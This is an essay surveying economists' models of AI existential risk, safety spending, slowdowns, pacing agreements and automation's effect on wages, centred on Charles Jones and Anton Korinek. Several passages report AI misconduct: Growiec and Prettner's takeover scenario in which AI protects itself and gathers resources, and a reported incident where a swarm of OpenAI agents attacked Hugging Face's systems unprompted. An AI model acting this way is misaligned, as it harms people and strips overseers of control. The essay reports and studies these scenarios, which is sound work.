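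If the researchers' median estimate of 5% is right, very large spending is still justified. At Jones's more cautious 1%, it is justified only if safety spending works better than he assumes, which it might. In his model, the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the thousandth billion, but in most fields of research the first money goes to the most promising work.

In talks, Jones uses a smaller figure that is easier to defend. He says that even a selfish society could easily justify spending $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of GDP. Over ten years this comes to $1 trillion, which would have to save 100,000 lives in expectation if each is valued at $10 million. For 340 million Americans, that means cutting the risk from 1% to 0.97%. Under the baseline assumptions, the money would cut it only to about 0.99%, so spending would have to be nearly three times as effective as Jones assumes.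 Nobody has measured how effective it is, but this requirement doesn't seem demanding.

Jones finished an early draft in January 2025 and the version with these results in March. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), is a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek (2026). Its abstract repeats the claim about 1% of GDP. One of the few changes is the period of danger, which is now the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. According to Gilson (2026), Jones was still giving the average of 8% and a minimum of 1%, or more than $310 billion a year, in January 2026.

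### What o1 changed

In a San Francisco talk in September 2025, Jones described how he came to take AI seriously. Until the previous October he had tried ChatGPT about once a month, and the best use he had found for it was writing a birthday card to his mother-in-law. After OpenAI released o1, he gave o1 Pro, a more powerful version, a problem he had spent a couple of hours on at his whiteboard that morning, about how many people there should be in the future. After five minutes, it produced five pages of equations with the right answer. "Holy cow, this is doing what I can do," he remembered thinking. He has since seen it make mistakes and says he was lucky the first time.

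This came too late to explain his interest in extinction risk, but it changed his sense of how much time was left. He told the audience that he asked himself whether society was massively under-investing in safety "kind of after seeing this o1 Pro". That fits the date of his early draft, about three months after the episode. The paper's first footnote also gives evidence of how fast AI was improving, with o1 scoring 78% on a test of PhD-level science questions and o3, which OpenAI previewed a few months later, scoring 87.7%. Human experts in the field scored about 70%.

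A model's ability to solve growth equations is evidence about capability, but it offers little direct evidence about whether AI would harm anyone. Jones responded by changing his question, from how much danger to accept in exchange for growth to how much to spend on safety while there is still time. He did not raise his estimate of the risk, and the baseline in the new paper is 1%, well below the researchers' median.

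He predicted in that talk that AI would change the economy profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five, and he treated continued growth of 2% a year as the worst case. He estimated that all the companies together spent perhaps $1 billion a year on AI safety, about a hundredth of what he considered easy to justify.

By 2026 Jones expected harm to come sooner than growth, for the reason he had illustrated with a chain. His new simulations, in which growth took decades to speed up, had at first reassured him that dangerous AI would take decades too. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calculates that even an infinite amount of software would make Americans only 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP and other tasks would still hold the economy back. An AI that good at software could still do enormous damage by hacking a bank or, as he adds in the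 abstract of his essay of the same name, a virology laboratory.

Mythos, a model from Anthropic, reinforced Jones's worry. McDowell quotes him as saying that with Mythos, AI already seems able to hack computers as well as the best human. This bears more directly on the danger than o1's equations did, since hacking is one of the harms he fears. He also called the next five years pivotal. Even so, Gilson reports that Jones does not consider himself a "doomer" and thinks a 1% probability is enough to justify large spending.

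### What asteroid defence implies

Economists debated the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research workshop on transformative AI in September 2025. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that the paper was central to the discussion about whether a superintelligence might kill everyone. He highlighted an objection from Judith Chevalier of Yale, who inferred a much lower value of life from government spending on stopping asteroids.

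Posner had used asteroid spending to work out how likely a disaster would have to be to justify it. *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's published comment (2025), instead starts from an estimate of the risk and works out the cost per life saved. She put the yearly chance that an asteroid destroys the United States or a substantial part of it at 2.4 in a million. NASA knocked a harmless asteroid off its path in 2022, and she guessed that its programme had halved the danger. Over ten years this lowers each American's risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,000 expected lives among 340 million people. The programme cost $3 billion by a generous estimate, or roughly $750,000 a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones's paper.

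The estimate is rough. Chevalier counts any asteroid that hits the United States and is big enough to destroy one city as if it killed every American. Leaving those strikes out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, while counting protection beyond the first ten years would lower it again. Either way, it stays far below the value US agencies use for road safety or air pollution.

If $750,000 were the right value, Jones's model would recommend spending nothing at a 1% risk. Chevalier still calls his main conclusion, that society should invest significantly against the danger, seemingly "incontrovertible". She accepts that his numbers may be a fair guide to what society ought to spend if extinction is as bad as the sum of all the deaths, but her evidence shows what governments actually do. Public indifference is an unlikely explanation for their behaviour, since 60% of American adults in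 a 2023 survey she cites wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9% opposed it. She suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, a problem that would be worse for AI, where even experts disagree about the probability.

Chevalier also questions the Covid comparison. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. If American safety research prevents extinction, it saves everyone, including the citizens of countries that paid nothing, so those countries have a reason to let the United States pay. This already happens with asteroid defence, where Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States and other countries spend almost nothing. She adds that with AI, some countries might do worse than free-ride, by speeding up their own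 development while others hold back.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had raised related doubts in the summer of 2025 in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He noted that Covid deaths and the cost of preventing them were easy to identify, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what to invest in. He thought climate change, on which the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP, might be a better comparison.

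Lashkari also pointed to studies of how the value of life rises with income, which imply a curvature of utility between about 0.3 and 0.8, well under the 2 that Jones assumes. Using these lower values would not change the spending results much, but in *The A.I. Dilemma* a planner with a curvature below 1 accepts almost any risk of extinction for enough wealth. Few people would do the same, so either the studies or Jones's framework must be a poor guide to decisions about extinction.

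### Whether money can buy safety

Jones's model includes a curve for how much risk falls as spending rises, but the paper doesn't describe what the money would pay for. In San Francisco he raised the question himself and answered, "Clearly, I don't know." He suggested that companies could give safety researchers more computing power, as OpenAI once promised to do with 20% of its own, and that developers could concentrate on narrow medical systems.

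Gans wrote more bluntly that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence was to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, and that this would not happen because AI is worth too much. His claim is probably too strong. He gave no evidence that safety research is useless, and research that detects dangerous behaviour before a company releases a model could reduce the risk without slowing every other use of AI. Lashkari was more careful, observing that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect how fast AI develops. He added that total investment in AI was only about 1% of GDP. Jones's minimum would therefore be about equal to that total, and it is hard to imagine safety work on that scale leaving the rest of the industry unchanged.

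Jones's preferred policy is a very large tax on the chips that companies use to train AI, perhaps ten times their price, because buyers who already pay so much would hardly notice a 10% tax. The tax would slow development, and the revenue would pay for safety research. He expects that China would agree to something similar because it doesn't want to be wiped out either, and that outside inspectors could check whether both countries were collecting the tax.

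If slowing down is the main way to make AI safer, reducing the risk means waiting longer for growth and medical progress rather than spending more on research. By the numbers in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year without an AI that speeds up growth and lengthens lives is about as bad as 0.6 percentage points of extinction risk. Jones assumes in the later paper that the risk is 1% and that half of it can be removed. Safety work could then reduce the risk by at most 0.5 points, so even one year of delay would not be worthwhile. With a 5% risk, it could reduce the risk by up to 2.5 points, which would be worth a delay of about four years.

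## Should AI be slowed while the danger is uncertain?

Jones could estimate the value of a year's delay only by assuming how large the danger is and how much of it safety work can remove, and nobody has measured either. From 2023 onwards, other economists built this uncertainty into their models and asked how fast a society should adopt a technology while it is still finding out whether the technology is catastrophic. Catastrophe had been a regular variable in climate economics since Weitzman, and within three years it became one in the economics of AI too. The models disagree about slowing down, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether people learn anything by waiting and whether standing still is safe.

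### Waiting in order to learn

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT argued for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They assume that a new technology raises growth wherever firms adopt it but may also cause a disaster, and that some industries could not go back to the old technology afterwards. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster makes it a little more likely that it is safe. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first and faster as confidence grows.

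Suppose, for example, that AI would add $1 trillion a year for 20 years, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would wipe out those gains and do $100 trillion of irreversible damage. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $8 trillion. If a year of trials would reveal the flaw, waiting would give up a year of benefits but avoid the damage, raising the expected value to 0.9 × 19 = $17.1 trillion.

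If the damage would cost only $1 trillion to repair, adopting now is worth $17.9 trillion, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is also worse if the trials reveal nothing, because adopting a year later is then worth only $7.1 trillion, compared with $8 trillion for adopting now.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives as time passes, whereas Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that this result generally favours faster adoption. Under Gans's assumption, a society that kept AI in the laboratory would learn nothing by waiting. Which assumption fits probably depends on the harm. Lawyers who used chatbots found that the software invents court cases, and the mistakes were small enough to correct. Nobody would want to learn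 through use that a system can disable a power grid. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and derive a speed limit that adapts to the evidence.

### Developers who do not bear the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that private firms adopt a dangerous technology too quickly because they count all of their profits but only part of the damage. The textbook remedy is to charge them for the rest of the damage. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied such remedies in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to Gan, they showed that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

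Making developers pay for disasters can fail to prevent a dangerous release when they disagree about the risk. Suppose the government makes any developer whose system causes a disaster pay for the full damage of $100 billion, and releasing the system would earn $5 billion. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects to pay $10 billion and holds the system back, but one who puts it at 1% expects to pay $1 billion and releases it. The most optimistic developer, who may well be the most mistaken, therefore decides for everyone. A $100 billion bill would also bankrupt most companies, so a small one can ignore much of that liability.

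Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that compulsory testing, combined with liability for harm, comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap. That condition is hard to meet for catastrophic AI risk, because a test would have to reveal how a system would behave with powers that nobody has yet given it.

### When standing still is dangerous

In their 2026 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a reason for faster technological progress. They separate danger that builds up over time from danger that comes with each new invention, however slowly it arrives. An existing nuclear arsenal is an example of the first kind, because the cumulative chance that someone uses it grows for as long as it exists.

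Suppose humanity faces a 1% yearly chance of extinction until it is rich enough to pay for its own protection. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 40%. If faster growth shortens the wait to 25 years, the risk falls to 22%. The inventions are equally dangerous at either speed, so the faster route is safer overall. This holds only if stagnation is unsafe and, as in Aschenbrenner's first version, richer societies spend much more on safety.

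The argument that slowing AI would delay its help against other extinction risks depends on how large those risks are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with ten percentage points of that from AI. On Ord's estimates, the remaining risk is less than 0.1% a year, so safety research could easily make up for the risk added by a one-year delay. A pause is worth less after companies have deployed dangerous systems, because those systems can still cause a disaster during it.

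### Doing without transformative AI

Growiec and Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, went further than the others in this group. They define transformative AI more strictly than most, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect that once human work no longer limits output, the economy will grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, a rate they estimate at 20% to 30% a year.

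Growiec and Prettner also expect AI to take over. They argue that firms and armies that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to those that don't, so people will hand over control bit by bit. An AI with almost any long-term goal also has reason to protect itself and gather resources. They treat the takeover as irreversible and assume that a single system ends up in charge. The outcome then depends on whether people gave that system the right goals beforehand. In their best scenario, it maximises human welfare forever. In the others, humanity dies out, either at once or later, when a random event or a new capability triggers it.

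A planner who compares these futures will give up a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If nobody can reduce it to zero, the planner often prefers not to develop transformative AI at all. Growiec and Prettner conclude that this can change only if one assumes that satisfaction keeps rising without limit as people get richer.

In Jones's model, a ceiling on satisfaction isn't enough to justify doing without AI. With a utility curvature of 2, which imposes such a ceiling, the planner accepts at most a 7.1% existential risk, even for infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner cite a forecast from the site Metaculus that put the chance of AI causing extinction or something close to it by 2100 at about 8%, so the planner would turn the AI down. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same planner accepts a risk of up to 30%.

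### The companies ask for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for delay. In July, 1,386 employees of companies that build the most advanced models signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in early September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had a shared set of safety standards.

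Amodei (2026) then set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

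Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". This corresponds to the case in the invented example above where researchers learn nothing from a year of trials. He now considers the models an excellent source of evidence and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

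His plan would let companies keep training new models. Each company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI also committed to the outside evaluators and that its head, Sam Altman, supported pacing progress, but that some other technology leaders resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

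### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first might be to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe at about 1%, which adds up to 11% over a year. The second might be to delay no new capability by more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake.

Gan models an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats the best human experts at nearly all mental work. During this period, a company uses half of its computing power for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI for good if there is no slowdown. That figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes AI forecasts, and Gan says he did not estimate it from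 data.

Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the danger nearly six times. Gan calculates that this would take about 17 months if the company put all its computing power into safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is only half as productive, the work takes 34 months and the regulator has to break one of the promises.

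He looks most closely at a policy of learning first and building later, in which the company stops capability research, works only on safety, and then repeats its original development path up to a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so research that would have taken half of the company's computers takes only an eighth of them after a year's wait, and much of the rest can still be used for safety research. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

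For anyone who accepts a 75% risk, the delay is clearly worthwhile, because it removes 67 percentage points of risk, while by Jones's numbers a year of waiting does about as much harm as 0.6 points. If the same policy cut a 1% risk in the same proportion, to about 0.11%, the delay would still be worthwhile. It would not be if the policy removed only half of the risk, the most that Jones thought safety work could do. So at low risks the answer depends on how much safety research achieves, and Gan says only that nobody has measured this.

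Anthropic has so far offered to wait much less than a year. In late November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He rejected the assumption, made by Jones's planner in *The A.I. Dilemma*, that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve its successors. In Gan's scenario, 14 days with every computer working on safety would lower the danger by only about 10%, and Anthropic has not promised to stop other capability research during the wait.

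The sharpest criticism came from outside economics. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematical statistician Häggström (2026) called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thought it a step in the right direction but wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Gan's model has only one year, even though Gan fitted his scenario to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

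A company can also increase safety research without delaying anything by using some of the computing power that serves its customers. In Gan's paper on allocating computing power, the risk falls from 75% to 51% if customers give up services worth about two months of their average use over the 18-month period and the company does most of the safety work early. Early work helps more because it protects against every later model. If the risk starts at 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

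If computers can serve customers as soon as researchers no longer need them, delaying capability research causes a large economic loss, and customers should give up the computing power instead. If the computers can't be switched straight away, slowing research causes the smaller loss. The same is true when research already uses most of the computers, because taking a few away causes little delay. Gan puts the tipping point at 64% and cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went on something other than paying customers. On those accounts, slowing research would cause the smaller loss.

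### If a rival might press ahead

Gan's deadline represents a competitor who never reacts to what the company does. Fudenberg and Koh, economic theorists from MIT and Columbia, let the competitor react in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without any government telling them to.

Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Suppose a company's profits rise by 20% a year when it develops at full speed and fall by 10% a year when its rival does, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both develop only as fast as safety research advances, their profits grow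 by 5% a year and there is no risk of disaster.

Racing therefore adds five percentage points of growth. If racing carries a yearly chance of disaster below 5%, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the companies will not keep pace with safety, because either of them gains by racing. Between 5% and 10%, both would be better off pacing, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. Above 10%, pacing can still last but constant racing cannot, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

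These companies tolerate a lot of danger because they count only their own lost profits. Jones's planner, who also counts everyone's lives, would accept a yearly risk of at most 1.67% in return for 10% growth. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider loss would find it easier to slow down together.

Policy can do the most in the middle range, where secrecy matters. Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. A company that secretly races for a year while its rival keeps to the agreed pace gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed development, and the rival finds out too late to undo it. If the gap between internal use and release is long enough, the agreement fails. Outside evaluators with an employee's access would let the rival find out sooner, which gives an economic reason for the first step in Amodei's plan. Fudenberg and Koh think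 their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's papers, considers a race between two countries in which the chance of catastrophe is 80% without a pause. A one-year pause by the leading country alone lowers that chance to 29%, and a one-year pause by both lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. An agreement is useful because it allows a longer pause. The leading country would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than a year, but the two countries could pause together for two years, which would lower the chance to 7%.

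The 7% figure applies only if the danger ends everywhere once the first country has safely finished developing its AI. If the other country still has to go through its own dangerous period, the two-year pause leaves a risk of 79%, almost as high as with no agreement. An agreement would therefore also have to settle what the second country does after the first one finishes.

### Experiments and walls

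Economists who replied in prose cared more about what a slowdown would prevent. Fudenberg and Koh cite a September column by Tyler Cowen, who doubts that much can slow AI, as one version of the argument that a rival will press ahead. They also mention critics outside economics, such as the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

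In October, Acemoglu and Joshua Gans argued on Twitter over a related question, though neither was answering Amodei directly. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, describes Acemoglu's remedy for badly behaved AI as walls that would confine it to safe uses. Gans calls this "anti-experimentation". He writes that if governments had taken that approach from the start, most people would never have used AI. He admits a personal interest, since his own start-up would probably have been illegal. He would rather deal with harms after they occur, and he is optimistic because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions".

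The comparison with people is weak for catastrophic harm. The police can arrest a dangerous person, and that person cannot make thousands of copies of himself first. Managing harm afterwards works when the damage is repairable, which is also when the invented example favoured adopting AI at once. Gans's point about experiments is stronger, but it is a better argument against walls than against pacing. Under Amodei's plan, people could keep using and learning from the models already released while companies took longer to build the next ones.

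## What led Anton Korinek to treat transformative AI as urgent?

Arguments for slowing AI assume that it will soon be powerful enough to matter. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has worked from that assumption since 2015. By his account, almost nobody in economics took it seriously then. He has written much less about extinction than Jones has, and much more about what happens to people when the economy no longer needs their work.

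### Expectations before ChatGPT

Korinek spent his early career studying financial crises. As a teenager in Austria he had taught himself to program and studied neural networks, so he paid attention when progress in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, sped up in the early 2010s. In Sablik's *Anton Korinek* (2025), an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he says he was persuaded by the argument that the brain is a very complicated neural network, so if artificial networks can already do some impressive things, they may in time do everything else that brains do, and the question is how soon.

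Transformative AI became a personal concern for Anton Korinek when his first child was born in 2015. He expected AI to become very powerful within a couple of decades, and almost certainly within his daughter's lifetime. According to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026), he warned his future colleagues at Virginia that he was moving his research to AI, and they supported him.

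The comparison with the brain is good evidence that a physical network can be generally intelligent, but it can't show when AI will reach that point or whether today's methods will be enough. Korinek seems to recognize this. In The Ringer's *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics* (2025), he called the AI companies' plan to reproduce something like the brain's abilities a bet.

Korinek's early papers support his account of having seen transformative AI coming. His 2019 paper with Stiglitz on AI and inequality ended by speculating about superhuman AI and a "Malthusian destiny", a return to conditions before the Industrial Revolution, when most people had barely enough to live on. His growth survey with Trammell followed in 2020, and they have kept revising it, most recently in 2026.

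Before ChatGPT's release, Korinek and Balwit (2022) asked in *Aligned with Whom?* whose goals an AI system should serve. A system is directly aligned if it does what its operator wants, and socially aligned if it also considers everyone else it affects. A news feed that keeps people scrolling late into the night may be aligned with the company that runs it but badly aligned with its users. Better engineering can fix a system that misunderstands its operator, but it can't resolve a conflict between the operator and the public. To address such conflicts, Korinek and Balwit want governments to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new ones for AI systems themselves. The distinction between direct and social alignment gave economists something to contribute, because they have long studied harms that one party imposes on others.

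### A demonstration in September 2022

Korinek saw his first demonstration of a modern chatbot two months before ChatGPT was released. He told Sablik that he was "quite blown away" and realised that powerful general-purpose systems would arrive much sooner than he had expected. He asked himself how to spend the time left before machines could do research better than he could, and decided to work on the economic questions that AI raises and stay at the forefront of using it.

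The second decision led to a paper in early 2023 that described 25 uses of language models in research, from brainstorming to mathematical derivations. Korinek has kept updating the guide since, and he now uses AI at almost every stage of his work. He says reasoning models have saved him a lot of time on formal proofs since autumn 2024. The same generation of models shocked Jones, but Korinek had changed his plans two years earlier, and the models mostly shortened his workdays.

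His forecasts also rose. In 2023, shortly after GPT-4, he and his co-authors predicted that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth for a decade. By April 2026, in Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, he considered growth above 10% possible and some kind of takeoff in the next couple of years "quite likely". He also said he could not tell whether very fast growth would come in three years or ten.

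Korinek's main reason was the trend in the technology. The resources that companies spend on training the best systems have roughly tripled every year for about 15 years, and he sees no clear ceiling on how much the systems can improve. When a famous economist told him that history is a better guide to the future than science fiction, he replied that he was extrapolating measured relationships. His critics are also extrapolating, from two centuries of growth at 2% or 3% a year. So far, both trends have continued. Korinek told Cole that in the large economic statistics "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

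Korinek acknowledges that he could be wrong. AI spending can't keep tripling forever, because it would soon exceed the whole economy. If the money runs out before AI can improve itself, progress could slow for years. He estimates that purely mental work is only 10% to 20% of the economy, so software without robots would leave most of the economy untouched. He thinks the strongest objection is that extra intelligence may bring diminishing gains, so that even a mind far more intelligent than any human's could solve problems only a little better.

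His most recent work is about whether AI that does AI research could overcome these limits. With Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden, he models several feedback loops that reinforce one another. Better software helps to write better software and design better chips, better chips can run more software, and a richer economy can build more chips. He told Cole that if companies fully automate AI research, a growth explosion could follow "within as little as three years", but Ruan describes the conditions for such an explosion as demanding.

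### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek's best-known model, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), is about wages. It divides all human work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers needs almost none, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal, although people find it easy. Both machines and people can do the tasks below a certain point in the ranking, and only people can do the tasks above it. This frontier moves up every year as computers improve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when it passes the most computationally demanding task that people can do.

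The economy needs every kind of task, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. When machines do the easy tasks in abundance, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, which pushes wages up. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Whether wages rise or fall overall depends on how quickly the economy builds machines.

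Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and K the number of machines per worker, counting as one machine whatever does as much of a task as one person. People stay scarce, and earn more than a machine does, only as long as

K > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ).

This takes more than four machines per worker when 80% of tasks are automated, nine when 90% are, and 99 when 99% are. When all tasks are automated, no number of machines is enough.

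The parameters that Korinek and Suh choose make the wage easy to calculate. While people are scarce, output per worker is

Y = A ÷ [Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)²],

where A is the level of technology, and the wage is Y² × (1 − Φ)² ÷ A. Their economy starts with A at 0.5, 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 machines per worker. Output is then 2.14 and the wage 1.40, so workers receive 66% of income, about as much as they do today. Setting the starting wage at 100, the formulas give these wages as automation advances:

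| Tasks automated | Wage with 4.6 machines per worker | Wage with 9.2 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

If the economy builds no new machines, wages fall from the start. If it doubles its stock of machines, wages are 19% above their starting level when 80% of tasks are automated, and 63% below it at 90%. Once people are no longer scarce, the wage equals what a machine earns, which is A, and adding machines does not raise it.

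In their central scenario, machines take over the remaining 39% of tasks evenly over 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. After that, the economy grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years, while wages stay at that lower level. If automation takes five years instead, wages collapse after about three.

In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. Wages collapse at first, then recover after about nine years, when the economy has built enough machines to make labor scarce again. If the tail is long enough and automation is slow, wages can rise forever.

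The wage collapse depends on assumptions that could easily fail. Korinek and Suh hold technology constant in these scenarios, so nothing raises wages once labour stops being scarce. When they let machines do research as well, technology improves and wages rise with it. People may also prefer human priests and judges even when machines could do the job, which would keep some labour scarce. The model has a single household that owns all the machines, so nobody in it becomes poor. In a real economy, a family that lives on wages and owns no shares would lose most of its income while the country got richer, which is why so much of Korinek's work is about taxes and distribution.

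The five- and 20-year timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, who gave that range in May 2023 for when AI would match people. About a decade ago Hinton also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Korinek points out that hospitals still need them.

Even so, the model gives a reason to slow AI that doesn't involve catastrophe. Korinek and Suh calculate that slower automation could bring workers large gains, though the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output. A planner might accept that loss for the workers' sake.

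### Wages, power and extinction

In a December 2025 lecture at a workshop on life after AGI, Korinek divided the subject into "the good" (growth), "the bad" (lost work and inequality) and "the ugly" (the danger from AI itself). He said he unfortunately did not have much to say about the last. The Future of Life Institute's *Anton Korinek on Automating Work and the Economics of an Intelligence Explosion* (2024) has a similar emphasis. The institute exists largely because of existential risk, but the topics listed for its interview with him are wages, retraining, basic income, an intelligence explosion and the structure of the AI industry.

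Korinek leaves catastrophic scenarios out of his papers, but he does not dismiss the danger. When Sablik asked about catastrophic outcomes, he said that he would not rule them out and, citing Jones's calculations, that society should spend more to prevent them. He gave no probability. He explained that he concentrates on scenarios where an economist can help, and that he hopes somebody else is thinking about the worst ones. This is a sensible division of labour, but the absence of those scenarios from his papers is not evidence that they are unlikely.

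Korinek told Sablik that governance must be able to handle an "unprecedented power concentration". On Clearer Thinking, he agreed with the host that a government could become "really dystopian" if it gave every citizen an AI agent as a spy. In the same conversation he said that GDP could keep growing without humans, which is a problem for any model that measures success by output. He expects that how to make sure intelligent machines still care for people's well-being will become one of the most important questions, though in what he called the far future of AI.

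Korinek wants governments to plan for several scenarios and adopt the right plan as evidence comes in. Roughly two-thirds of income, and probably a larger share of tax revenue, comes from work, so he would shift taxes towards consumption and eventually, if machines do most of the work, towards the capital behind AI.

### Building a field

Korinek thinks economists found these questions hard because they have argued for 200 years against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to go round, and so against the fear that machines cause lasting unemployment. He told Sablik that this habit makes it difficult for them to change course if the fear comes true for different reasons.

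In August 2025, Korinek launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia, which runs scenario-planning workshops for scholars in every field. That year he also published a research agenda with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of Toronto. It names nine great challenges: growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics, information, safety, human well-being and the transition itself. Most economists would not have listed safety in 2022.

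The National Bureau of Economic Research, the main network of American academic economists, held a workshop on the subject that September, where Jones presented his paper on safety spending. Economists writing about transformative AI now had a place to present their papers and colleagues to criticise them. Korinek credits the bureau with making it normal to discuss such questions. In July 2026 he, Agrawal and Brynjolfsson helped organise a public statement, "We Must Act Now".

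### Working for an AI company

In June 2025, Korinek joined a ten-member council that advises Anthropic on the economic effects of AI (Hendrick 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In March 2026, Anthropic named him a founding hire of the Anthropic Institute, its internal think tank. He is on leave from the University of Virginia and leads the institute's research on transformative AI.

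Other economists followed. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported that Jones had also joined Anthropic and that Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago had gone to Google. Both are on leave from their universities, as is OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji of Duke. Jones made his June remarks about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos at about the time he joined the company.

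Critics told Tiku that this harms the public. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI and workers, said few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust, so it matters if they can't speak freely. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought even the prospect of a job could narrow what researchers study and recommend. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, compared the economists with climate researchers at Exxon. He said former academics had sent him papers their new employers would not let them publish, but he named no company, so nobody can check the claim.

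Korinek had expected very powerful AI for ten years before Anthropic gave him a seat on its council, and he had published the wage model a year before the appointment, so the appointment cannot explain how he came to hold his views. It is more likely that companies hire economists who already share their expectations. Tiku notes that Korinek, Jones and Imas had all published research on the potential benefits of highly advanced AI. The presence of eminent economists at AI companies therefore partly reflects the companies' choices and is not fully independent evidence that AI is important. Korinek had also received money from people worried about AI before he joined the council. The Institute for New Economic Thinking lists the Effective Altruism Long-Term Future Fund among his supporters.

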